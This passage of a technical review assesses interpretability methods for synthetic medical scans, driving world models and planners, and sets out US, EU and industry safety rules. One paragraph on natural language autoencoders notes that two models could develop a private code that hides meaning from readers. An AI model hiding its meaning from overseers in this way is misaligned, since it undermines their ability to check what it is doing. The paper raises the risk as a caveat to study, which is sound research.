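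The most promising use for activations may be to recognise unfamiliar scans. The first GAN's training data did not include sharp images, and the number of flagged CT patches rose from 451 on smooth images to 787 on sharp ones. Activations might reveal that an image differs from the training data before anyone has a reference scan. A fair test would compare this approach with checking the scanner settings, which would catch the change of filter without any interpretability method. Activations would be more useful if they could detect differences that the settings don't show, such as unusual anatomy.

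### Prototype explanations of synthetic breast scans

A synthetic scan doesn't represent a particular patient, so there is no true image to compare it with. Researchers may instead want to know which training scans its details came from. In *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models* (2026), Dey and Saikia trained a diffusion model on 11,860 breast MRI images and tried to explain its output with prototypes. A prototype is a set of features from a small patch of a training image, chosen to represent a common pattern such as a type of tissue.

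A separate network compares each part of a generated scan with every prototype. It takes the best match for prototype j as its similarity g_j, then converts the similarities into influence scores that add up to 1:

influence_j = exp(g_j) / Σ_k exp(g_k)

The "faithfulness score" combines these with the correlation between each of the m prototypes and the matching region of the scan:

F = (1/m)·Σ_j influence_j · corr(p_j, x)

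Suppose two prototypes have influences of 0.8 and 0.2 and correlations of 0.5 and 0.1. The score is then (0.40 + 0.02)/2 = 0.21. The best of three prototype methods scored 0.1534, and the others scored 0.1420 and 0.0965.

The score measures whether parts of the finished picture resemble the prototypes. That resemblance makes an explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the training images behind the prototypes influenced the picture. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure faithfulness to the diffusion model, because the formula uses nothing from the model's weights, activations or denoising steps. If two different models produced the same picture, their explanations would get the same score, and so would an explanation of a real scan with the same pixels.

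The scale is also hard to interpret. The influences add up to 1 and no correlation can exceed 1, so the score can't exceed 1/m, where m is the number of prototypes. With ten prototypes, even a perfect match would score only 0.1, and a score of 0.1534 is possible only with six or fewer. Scores from methods with different numbers of prototypes are therefore not directly comparable.

Dey and Saikia also displayed the model's noise estimates during generation, and the outline of the breast gradually appeared in them. This shows when the structure emerges, but not which training scans the model learned it from. The removal tests used in data attribution could show whether the training scans behind a prototype affect the images the model generates.

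The generated scans had an FID of 1.39, which is very low but doesn't rule out copies of patients' scans.

### Counterfactual X-rays

Counterfactual images can help explain diagnostic software as well as generative models. Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a 90 per cent probability of a collapsed lung, and the image also shows a drainage tube that doctors use to treat this condition. If removing only the tube lowers the probability to 30 per cent, the classifier has been relying on the treatment as a shortcut. It might miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has not yet been treated. The change in probability alone doesn't show whether the tube is a legitimate sign of the disease, but a physician is well placed to recognise that it is a shortcut.

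Researchers also use counterfactuals to highlight signs of disease. In *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* (2025), Siddiqui, Tirunagari and colleagues use a diffusion model to produce a healthy version of an abnormal chest X-ray, then subtract one image from the other. The difference is meant to show which parts of the X-ray are relevant to the diagnosis.

The difference map accurately shows what the diffusion model changed, but those changes may not correspond to the disease. The model could alter healthy tissue or leave some effects of the disease in place. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the second problem in earlier methods, which might remove a brain tumour but leave the surrounding tissue displaced. They evaluate their own method with FID and measures of structural similarity between real and generated images. These scores can measure how realistic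 the images look, but not whether the map marks the right areas.

Min, You and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, try to prevent unwanted changes by limiting where the model can edit. Their system, InstructX2X, follows instructions to add or remove a finding in a chest X-ray, or to change its severity. They trained it on pairs of X-rays of the same patient at different times, with descriptions of what had changed. The full dataset has 21,957 examples.

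To choose the region, InstructX2X first estimates the noise with the instruction and again with an empty one. The difference shows where the instruction affects the model's output:

R = normalise|ε(with instruction) − ε(without instruction)|

It multiplies this map by a mask M of places where the finding usually occurs:

G = M × R

For example, if R is 0.5 at a location inside the mask, G is also 0.5. Outside the mask, G is always zero. The model can change only locations where G is at least 0.1, and the system restores the original content everywhere else at each denoising step. Users see G as a coloured overlay called the guidance map.

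The table compares InstructX2X with two earlier editing systems. The disease score measures how well a classifier finds the intended conditions in the edited image. The race and age scores measure how well other networks can still predict the patient's recorded race and age. Higher is better for all three, and lower is better for FID.

| Images | Disease | Race | Age | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
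| Real X-rays | 84.66 | 99.56 | 88.83 | – |
| RadEdit | 82.80 | 80.33 | 48.24 | 26.31 |
| BiomedJourney | 81.27 | 79.07 | 64.37 | 12.46 |
| InstructX2X without the region limit | 83.54 | 96.15 | 82.04 | 1.92 |
| InstructX2X with the region limit | 83.33 | 97.65 | 82.84 | 2.64 |

InstructX2X preserved race and age much better than the earlier systems, but most of this improvement was present without the region limit. Adding the limit raised the race score by 1.5 points and the age score by 0.8, but made the disease score and FID slightly worse. It had a larger effect on the KL divergence between the average disease predictions for real and edited images, which fell from 14.99 to 7.88 (lower is better). Much of the overall gain therefore probably came from the training data or other parts of the design.

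The guidance map is more trustworthy than a typical heatmap because the system uses it to decide where edits can happen. It therefore accurately shows where the model can make changes, apart from any small alterations by the autoencoder. It doesn't explain why the model drew a particular shadow there or show whether that shadow is medically correct.

The mask is also less specific than it appears. The researchers built it from boxes that radiologists drew on other patients' X-rays, and those boxes cover only eight findings. For any other finding, the mask is the whole image, so only R limits the edit.

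If the pixels outside the edited region stay the same, any change in a diagnostic classifier's output must come from inside that region. This narrows down a possible shortcut, but an edit that removes a tube could also alter the lung behind it. To rule out the lung changes as the cause, a researcher could make several versions of the edit and control edits that alter the lung texture but leave the tube in place.

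The disease score has a related weakness because it relies on a classifier that may itself use shortcuts. If that classifier treats a drainage tube as a sign of a collapsed lung, an editor could improve its score by adding a tube without changing the lung. Only an expert looking at the images would be likely to notice this. The paper mentions assessments by radiologists in its conclusion but reports no results from them.

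### Sparse autoencoders for medical image encoders

Sparse autoencoders could in principle reveal which features a medical image generator uses. But in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues apply them to encoders, which turn a scan into a list of numbers and do not generate images. An earlier chest X-ray study they cite also used an encoder.

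Wesp and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of two encoders, BiomedParse, which is designed for medical images, and the general-purpose DINOv3, for 909,873 CT and MRI slices. Anatomy classifiers that used only ten SAE features kept 87.8 per cent of the performance they had with BiomedParse's full output, and 82.4 per cent of the performance they had with DINOv3's.

They also tested a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, a control that many studies leave out. The SAEs explained between 58.7 and 91.5 per cent of the variance in its output, so some reconstructed it almost as well as those for the trained encoder. But the classifiers scored only 0.61 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.907 for the trained encoder's full output. Accurate reconstruction alone was therefore not evidence of medically useful features.

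A vision-language model tested the feature names by picking the right description of a feature's images from five options. It picked correctly for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features. These were the features that scored best for having a single meaning, so the results don't apply to all features. The dataset covers normal anatomy but not disease, so it is a poor source of features for tumours or bleeding.

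These features might still help to check synthetic scans. A developer could compare how often each feature is active in real and generated scans, and investigate any that are much rarer in the generated ones. This might reveal missing anatomy, much as Bau and colleagues found objects missing from GAN-generated pictures. The results would be easier to read than those of other tests of the output, but they wouldn't explain how the generator produced the scans.

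### Do these methods improve diagnosis?

None of these studies measured whether the checks and explanations helped doctors make better diagnoses. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes evaluating generated images at three levels: pixel accuracy, realism of features, and usefulness for clinical tasks. Most of the evidence here concerns the first two. The medical officer's review of flagged patches comes closer to the third, but it assessed errors in the images rather than decisions about patients.

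Kc and colleagues suggest two ways to connect hallucinations with diagnosis. Several readers could judge whether each patch that sFRC flags is a real or false alarm, though this would take a lot of work. Researchers could also take scans with known lesions, reconstruct them with different methods, and test whether lesion-detection software performs worse on images from the methods with more flagged patches.

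A direct test of a warning system would give radiologists fast scans of patients who had also had full scans. One group would make diagnoses from the reconstruction alone, and another from the reconstruction with warnings. Researchers would count missed lesions, false findings and requests for another scan. The requests matter because warnings could make radiologists doubt correct images. On the sharp CT images, for example, sFRC flagged an average of about four patches per image, and a full examination can contain hundreds of images. To test whether interpretability adds anything, researchers could give a third group warnings based on the network's activations, set to flag as many areas as the measurement-based warnings.

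## What does interpretability add to simulated driving scenes and the systems tested in them?

Developers of self-driving cars use image and video generators to make training data for the driving system and test scenes that might reveal its faults. They often generate scenes they can't easily record, so many simulated drives, unlike reconstructed medical scans, have no real counterpart.

Waymo, whose cars carry passengers without a driver, uses simulation to train and test its driving system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the system is trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises it for its actions. When another model flags poor driving on real roads, Waymo trains the system on better alternatives and tests the change in the simulator before release.

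### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated scenes for this purpose. It is an adaptation of Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. It produces camera images and also lidar data, which record distances measured with a laser. Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- Driving actions set the route of Waymo's own car. An engineer can replay a recorded drive and see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding.
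- The scene layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- Written descriptions set the weather or time of day, or specify an entire scene.

Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road. The company says it can explore situations its cars have never observed because Genie 3 was trained on a very large set of videos. The lidar data for such a scene are an extrapolation, since Waymo has no recording of the same situation to check them against. The model can also convert a dashcam video into a simulation with camera and lidar data.

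The announcement illustrates the model's realism with example videos. It gives no error rates, such as how often an object disappears or a car moves at an impossible speed. It also does not report whether the driving system behaves the same way in a generated scene as in the real one. Waymo could measure this by regenerating recorded drives, but it has no real drive to compare with a generated scene of something its cars have never encountered, such as an elephant.

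### How a realistic scene can mislead

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². It stops after v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 metres. The car behind brakes equally hard but takes 0.75 seconds to react, so it needs 15 + 25 = 40 metres to stop. The cars collide because it has only 10 + 25 = 35 metres.

Now suppose the generator makes the front car slow down at 4 m/s². That car travels 50 metres before it stops, so the car 10 metres behind has 60 metres to stop, and the driving system passes the test. Every frame could look perfect, yet the test has missed a dangerous following distance. If developers also train the system in this simulator, it could learn that a 10-metre gap is enough.

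The opposite error wastes engineers' time. If a parked car suddenly appears 10 metres ahead in the simulation, no driving system could stop, so the crash isn't evidence of a fault in the system being tested. An engineer who tries to fix the supposed fault might make the car brake for no reason on real roads.

### Physics inside video encoders

A developer could look for such errors in the finished video or check whether the model's activations represent physical quantities correctly. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, but with video encoders, which don't generate video. The paper leaves out diffusion generators because they spread their computation over many denoising steps.

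Researchers trained probes to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or change shape. In the encoder V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy rose sharply from near chance to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the layers, peaked in the middle third and then declined. Probes could read an object's speed from the early layers, but its direction of travel only from about a third of the way through. Direction was also spread over many dimensions, and the researchers had to change dozens of them together to control it.

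In a follow-up, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to change whether a smaller encoder represents a video as possible. Alam trained a probe with weights w at layer 5 to classify videos as possible or impossible, with 70.1 per cent accuracy, then added a multiple α of the direction w/‖w‖ to the activations. The probe classified every test video as impossible when α was 5 and as possible when α was −5.

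The edit at layer 5 had to work, because it changes the probe's score by a fixed amount:

w·(f + α·w/‖w‖) = w·f + α‖w‖

where f is the original activation. Edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, which Alam took as evidence that the physics representation is localised at or before layer 5. But the score came from the probe at layer 5, which an edit to a later layer cannot reach. The edits at layers 0 to 4 are more informative, since the network processed them before the probe read the result. Even these show only a change in a probe's output, because the encoder produces no video in which an object could start to fall differently.

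### Evidence from video generators

The probing method does carry over to generators. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied three of them, WAN, LTX and CogVideoX. To get activations for videos already known to be possible or impossible, they used inversion, running each generator backwards from the compressed video to noise:

Z_earlier = Z_later − Δt·v(Z_later)

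Here v is the predicted velocity and Δt is the step size. At the midpoint, probes on WAN's activations averaged 81.27 per cent accuracy in identifying impossible videos across two benchmarks, compared with 71.36 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2. The result depended on taking small steps. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still regenerated a recognisable video, but WAN's probe accuracy fell from 82 to 57 per cent.

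WAN's most readable block was number 22 of 30, later than in the encoders, which were most readable in their middle third. When the researchers added noise to one block at a time during generation, the blocks that most affected apparent plausibility were mostly among the first nine. As in Qwen-Image-Edit, the most readable block may not be the best one to change. However, a probe also judged the videos in this experiment, and noise in an early block may damage the whole picture as well as its physics.

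Esmati and colleagues also probed the compressed videos, where accuracy was no better than chance. They concluded that the generator itself constructs the physical signal, and that its activations can represent physics that its videos violate.

Ghorbani (2026) challenges this conclusion in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*. Ghorbani reproduced the direct test by averaging a compressed video over time, which removes much of the evidence. Suppose an object enters a scene and stays, written as 0, 0, 1, 1 over four frames. In an impossible version, it appears, vanishes and returns (0, 1, 0, 1). Both average 0.5, but the sizes of the changes between frames add up to 1 in the first video and 3 in the second.

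Ghorbani gave a linear classifier the size of these changes in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, and it correctly picked the impossible video in 77.9 per cent of pairs. The compressed video therefore did contain the signal, and the transformer made it easier to read. In the backward runs, the transformer's activations depend only on the compressed video and the prompt, so they cannot contain any information about plausibility beyond what is in those two inputs.

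The same issue arises during generation. Ghorbani tested whether activations provide more information than the model's current estimate of the finished result. The models tested generate human movement as joint positions, from which balance and falling speed can be calculated. The table shows how well different inputs, taken a fifth of the way through denoising, predicted the final movement. The scores are R², so 1 is a perfect prediction.

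| Input to the predictor | Balance | Fall rate of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Same property calculated from the estimate | 0.784 | 0.152 |
| Activations, linear probe | 0.850 | 0.374 |
| Estimate, carefully tuned predictor | 0.889 | 0.351 |
| Estimate and activations, carefully tuned predictor | 0.889 | 0.428 |

The activations' advantage in the first two rows, which suggests they contain hidden information about balance, disappears when the estimate is read equally carefully. The fall rate is an exception, but the gain from adding activations shrank to less than 0.02 by 60 per cent of the way through. Human movement is much simpler than a street scene, so these results may not apply to driving models. Still, they give developers a reason to try the model's own preview before building a probe.

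### Reading a scene and changing it

Engineers who use a simulator also need to edit its scenes, for example by moving a pedestrian. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested whether a position that can be read from a model's activations can also be set there. They trained small transformers to predict either moves in the board game Othello or the next view of two moving discs. Conventional simulators of the game and the discs supplied the correct result of every edit.

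Their edit index compares the model's new prediction with the correct outcomes with and without the edit:

index = (distance to unedited outcome − distance to edited outcome) / (sum of the two distances)

If the prediction is at a distance of 0.3 from the unedited outcome and 0.1 from the edited one, the index is the difference divided by the sum, or 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Success required an index of at least 0.4 and an improvement in the prediction as a whole. One method changed the activations until a linear probe gave the desired reading. Another, the inverse map, used a network trained to produce activations directly from a description of the scene.

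| World | Linear probe's score (1 is perfect) | Edit through probe | Edit with inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello, pieces never flip | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Moving discs | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

In the second row, the reading is perfect but there is almost no control. When pieces never flip, each square always has the same colour, so the model doesn't need to represent colour separately from position. For the discs, the model seems to shift recent views and gradually draw the next one without storing each disc's position in two dimensions. The inverse map works by writing part of that drawing.

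Brodjian and colleagues made the disc model easier to control by training it to form its internal representation before it received the next viewpoint to draw. In a version that saw the discs through only eight rays, this raised the index for edits through the linear probe from +0.21 to +0.55. A driving world model may similarly learn to represent the scene itself if it has to respond to many possible routes, but these experiments don't test that. They also score only the next prediction, whereas an engineer who moves a pedestrian needs the change to persist in later predictions.

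With Waymo's layout control, engineers don't need to find a position in the activations, but they would still need to measure how closely the generated scene follows the layout they asked for.

### Inside a driving planner

Researchers can also use interpretability to examine the system under test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues at Purdue University trained sparse autoencoders on a planner, a network that chooses the car's path. The planner takes the front camera image, four seconds of past motion and the intended route (left, right or straight on). It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds, estimates the error of each and picks the path with the lowest estimate.

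The researchers grouped features that tended to be active together and found four clusters. They labelled each cluster with the most common route intent in the scenes where it was strongest. The label of a scene's strongest cluster matched the scene's route intent 98.3 per cent of the time. The planner had received the intent as an input, so this result shows that the information was still present in the last layer, not that the planner had worked out from the road where to go.

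A better test combined 9,000 images with three intents and two past motions, and measured how much each input changed the features. The image accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variance directly. Another 18.5 per cent came from interactions, where the image's effect depended on the intent, the past motion or both. The remaining two-thirds did not involve the image. The planner does use the camera image, though the shares depend on which past motions the researchers chose, because two very different motions would lower the image's share.

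The team made counterfactual scenes to find features for particular objects. A vision-language model wrote an editing instruction for each photograph, and an image-editing model carried it out. The past motion and intent stayed the same. Changing a green light to red in one example strongly affected a few features and changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. Adding a stop sign in another example shortened the planned path.

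If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should respond to the red light and cause braking when researchers strengthen it. The response and the braking effect had the same sign in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, which means they shared only about 3 per cent of their variation. Some of the mismatch may come from the image editor, which could have altered more than the traffic light.

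The team also used the features to improve the planner. They trained an adapter, a small added network, to predict and correct the planner's errors in scoring the 50 paths. This reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the recorded one by 3.44 per cent, or about 5 centimetres from an average of 1.40 metres. An adapter that used the raw activations achieved 80 per cent of the improvement, so the sparse autoencoder contributed about 1 centimetre.

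All of these tests were open-loop, meaning that the planner proposed a path for each recorded moment, but the next image came from the recording regardless of that path. On a real road, when a car drifts slightly left, its camera view changes, and its errors can build up. A world model could generate those new views, but the results would then depend on whether its scenes were valid.

### How often is a test failure a false alarm?

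The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that developers often check generated scenes by looking at them. People can easily spot a missing road, but they would find it much harder to notice that a car is braking at half the correct rate.

The images on which a system fails need the closest inspection. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a method that alters existing images while trying to preserve whatever the system is supposed to recognise. In a test with an image classifier, people judged 99.7 per cent of a random sample of 300 altered images to be valid. They judged only 82.7 per cent of the images that the classifier got wrong to be valid, so about one in six apparent failures was a false alarm.

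These figures are compatible because the classifier is more likely to fail on a damaged picture. If 3 of 1,000 pictures are invalid and the classifier fails on 17, including those 3, then 18 per cent of its failures are false alarms. A high overall validity rate can therefore hide a much higher rate of invalid pictures among the failures. *RBT4DNN* (2025), which generates test images from written requirements, also examines the failing tests to estimate the rate of false positives.

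Automatic checks are not yet a good substitute for people. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) cites an earlier study by Riccio and Tonella in which automatic validators agreed with human judges at most 78 per cent of the time. These validators flag images unlike the training data, so in driving tests they might reject valid but unusual scenes, such as the one with the elephant, along with the faulty images.

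A stronger check is to recreate the scene in reality. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) did this for 53 scenes inside a car, with people in place of the simulated passengers. The system's results on the simulated and real images agreed in 89 per cent of cases. The simulated images came from conventional rendering software, so we can't infer from this figure how well a generative model would do. Many dangerous road scenes would also be impossible to recreate safely.

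None of these studies used a generator's activations to identify invalid scenes. The closest comparison comes from Ghorbani's movement models, whose most common fault was a body floating above the ground. A simple rule flagged a movement if the model's estimate a fifth of the way through denoising showed floating. For the two versions tested, 80 and 82 per cent of flagged movements ended up floating, and the rule caught 59 and 47 per cent of all floating movements. Stopping flagged movements early while keeping a final check saved between 3 and 10 per cent of the computation, about as much as a probe trained on the activations saved.

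### Comparing the evidence a driving system uses

A driving system can produce the same output in a real scene and its simulated copy for different reasons. It might steer by the lane markings in the real scene and by a pattern in the sky in the simulated one. A test in simulation would then be poor evidence of how the system behaves on a real road when the lane markings fade.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, looked for such cases with 96 real road scenes and copies from ten image generators. They tested three networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The size of the change in each part of the image forms a map M of the evidence the network relies on. They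 then compared the maps for the real and generated images:

distance = average of (M_real − M_generated)²

Suppose a map has two cells, one for the lane markings and one for the sky. If the map is (0.8, 0.2) for the real image and (0.2, 0.8) for the copy, the distance is 0.36, even if the steering angle is the same for both images.

In 426 of 2,880 combinations of scene, generator and network, the copy ranked well for appearance and output but badly for evidence. The rule ranks cases against one another and could pick out some even in a set of excellent copies, so this count isn't an error rate. A good rank also doesn't mean that the outputs matched closely. For the generator trained only to reproduce its target images, the drivable areas in the real and generated scenes had an average overlap of just 0.38.

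On 60 further pairs, the correlation between output agreement and evidence distance was between −0.07 and −0.02 for the three networks, so comparing outputs gave almost no indication of whether the evidence had changed. Noise in the maps could also produce a weak correlation, and a second way of making the maps ranked the generators differently for steering and lane lines. But when the researchers deliberately changed the evidence in a separate check, the method detected the change and output agreement did not.

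Safaei and colleagues also tried to use this kind of comparison to improve the generators. They trained nine of the ten with extra objectives, six of which rewarded preserving the evidence. None of the nine preserved it significantly better than the tenth, which had no extra objectives. An earlier study by the same group reported an improvement from adjusting a generator's settings instead of retraining its weights, but it also used a different test, so it is unclear why the results differ.

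## What do safety rules require, and can an explanation supply it?

A company that wants to sell a scanner or a driverless car has to convince outsiders that the product is safe. Safety rules can require information for users, such as instructions and known limits, and evidence of performance, mostly test results. They can also require insight into internals, meaning an account of how the trained network turns its input into its output. American and European rules rely mainly on user information and performance evidence. They seldom require insight into internals, and where they come close to requiring it, they don't specify a method.

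### American rules for medical devices

The most detailed American document is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It covers medical devices whose software uses an AI model, which would include a scanner that reconstructs images with a neural network. The guidance is not binding. The word "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation, and the legal duties come from the statutes and regulations that the guidance cites.

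The draft is also not final. In October 2026, the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for the next 12 months, along with drafting separate advice on generative AI, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The advice on generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

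The binding regulations apply to medical devices generally, with or without AI. Manufacturers must supply adequate directions for use. For many devices, they must also validate the design by testing it under actual or simulated conditions of use. After a device goes on sale, they must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. None of these rules requires a manufacturer to say which features a network uses or why it produced a particular image.

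Most of the draft's recommendations concern users and testing. The labelling should state that the device uses AI, describe the data behind it, and give its performance for different groups of patients. It should also list known limitations, including minor ones. For example, if the training data contained only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor may want to know that when the device suggests that diagnosis.

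The FDA recommends that manufacturers testing a device's performance fix the study plan in advance, keep the test data hidden from the developers and report the statistical uncertainty. Suppose the target is 90 per cent accuracy and a device is right in 95 of 100 cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 89 to 98 per cent, so the study has not shown that the device meets the target. If the device is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, the interval is about 93 to 96 per cent, which is enough to show that it meets the target. For software that helps doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device.

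The draft does ask for a technical description of the model that is detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent, including the architecture, loss function, parameters and training settings. Such a description explains how the company built the network. For a diffusion model, it could give the noise schedule, the number of layers and the training loss without showing why the model drew a particular blood vessel.

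The FDA's draft treats explanations of individual outputs as an optional part of the user interface. The FDA accepts that tools such as heatmaps can increase transparency and a user's confidence, but warns that badly designed ones could "significantly mislead users". It therefore recommends testing these tools on the people who will use them. It also notes that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it.

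According to the draft, suitable transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. This gives manufacturers a reason to provide it, but willingness to use a device doesn't measure its safety. The vision-language models that Cai and colleagues tested also accepted answers more often, including wrong ones, when the answers came with an explanation.

### The EU AI Act

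The EU AI Act, a binding regulation passed in 2024, treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as is usually the case for diagnostic imaging software. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as software that screens job applicants.

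Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. They must also describe any technical abilities that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 doesn't require the explanation to come from inside the network, so a manufacturer may be able to rely on clear instructions and well-tested measures of uncertainty. How much transparency is enough will depend on technical standards and, eventually, on the courts.

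Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions interpretation tools as one possible aid. For performance, Article 9 requires testing against measures set in advance, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

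Two other articles are less relevant to interpretability than they sound. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but it covers only the separately listed uses and concerns the system's role in the decision. Article 50 requires providers of image generators to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect. The mark identifies a picture's origin but doesn't show whether its contents are correct.

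### Rules and standards for vehicles

Cars are largely outside the Act. Articles 13 to 15 do not apply directly to products covered by EU vehicle-approval law, but the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence but requires them to show that the simulation is credible, partly by comparing it with physical tests. A developer using a generative world model for this purpose would have to provide such a comparison, which Waymo's announcement of its own model does not include.

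Developers also follow standards that are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but misses a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, both in the dangerous situations they know about and in those they have not yet found. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of work to AI components, including their training data, testing and monitoring in use.

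UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim that the product is safe. The standard sets no pass mark and doesn't prescribe a technology. An explanation of a network's internals could be part of a safety case, but the developer would have to show what it proves about safety.

The table summarises what each set of rules asks for.

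| Rules | Status | Information for users | Evidence of performance | Insight into internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device regulations | Binding | Directions for use | Design validation, reports of serious failures | No general duty |
| FDA draft guidance | Recommended | Data, performance, limitations | Studies planned in advance, results for subgroups | Description of the design; tests of any explanation tools |
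| EU AI Act, medical devices | Binding from August 2028 | Instructions, accuracy, risks | Tests of accuracy and robustness | Information that helps to explain output, where applicable |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Voluntary | Varies | Tests in many situations, argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Can support the argument |

### The argument from explanation to safety

Someone who offers an explanation as evidence of safety is relying on four premises:

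1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. It covers the failures that matter.
3. Someone can act on it.
4. Acting on it lowers the error rate more than testing alone would.

In medicine, the best-known case against this argument is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021). They argue that current methods are unlikely to give doctors explanations they can rely on for individual patients. They recommend thorough validation instead, both in the hospital that developed a system and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. They compare such systems to the painkiller paracetamol, which doctors trust because trials have shown that it is safe and effective, although scientists still disagree about how it works.

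The comparison is persuasive but limited, because a manufacturer can update a network, while a drug's formula stays the same. The scans it receives can also change when a hospital buys new equipment or treats different patients. The FDA notes that such changes can reduce performance without users noticing, and that testing before sale may not fully control the risk. Testing is therefore the stronger evidence for the conditions it covered, but other conditions still require evidence. Whether explanations can provide it depends on the four premises.

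### Faithful to the model

Many explanations of image models fail to satisfy the first premise or have never been seriously tested against it. A recent method for language models shows how an explanation can be useful even though its training does not reward faithfulness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction.

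A description can score well under this system without being true in the ordinary sense. The two models could in principle develop a private code in which "harbour" meant something unrelated to harbours. Both models start as copies of the model under study, which may encourage them to use words normally, and the descriptions did become more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still checked their case studies with independent methods, and an explanation offered as safety evidence needs at least as much checking.

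Some tests of faithfulness are circular. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) point out that comparing an explanation with human labels confirms the explanation only if the model already tracks the world correctly. Scoring word heatmaps against hand-traced objects has this weakness. If a model drew a dog by relying on the grass around it, an accurate heatmap would highlight the grass and get a low score.

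### Faithful to the model, but not to the world

Oh and Jin's main argument is that a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would still not show how the world works. They write the relationship as a chain:

f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the real process, h* is the model that approximates it, and g* is the explanation, which approximates the model. Reliability measures how well the model's predictions match the outcomes of f, and faithfulness measures how well g* matches h*. Neither measure uses information about the mechanism behind f, so improving both cannot show that the model shares that mechanism.

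For example, a car travelling at a given speed might need 25 metres to stop on a dry road and 50 metres on a wet one. Suppose a driving simulator uses a world model trained on videos in which every wet road is dark and every dry road is pale, and the model learns to set the braking rate by the darkness of the road. Its predictions are correct on roads like these, and a faithful explanation would show that it relies on darkness. But on newly laid asphalt, which is dark even when dry, the simulated car takes 50 metres to stop instead of 25.

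An engineer who read the explanation could spot the problem only if they already knew that tyre grip depends on how wet a road is, not how dark. Oh and Jin similarly argue that scientists can't get from a description of a model to a claim about the world without outside support, such as established theory, evidence from systems they already understand, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. A more detailed account of the network's circuits doesn't remove this need, because it still describes only the network.

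Oh and Jin, writing about scientific discovery, accept that reliability is enough for someone who only needs correct predictions. A hospital that reconstructs scans of patients like those in the validation study, for example, needs a low error rate, whether or not the network represents anatomy as an anatomist would. Their objection matters more when a developer uses an explanation to argue that a model will also be right in conditions nobody has tested. A feature for "wet road" in a world model is weak evidence that the model will simulate a flood correctly.

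### Failures that an explanation doesn't cover

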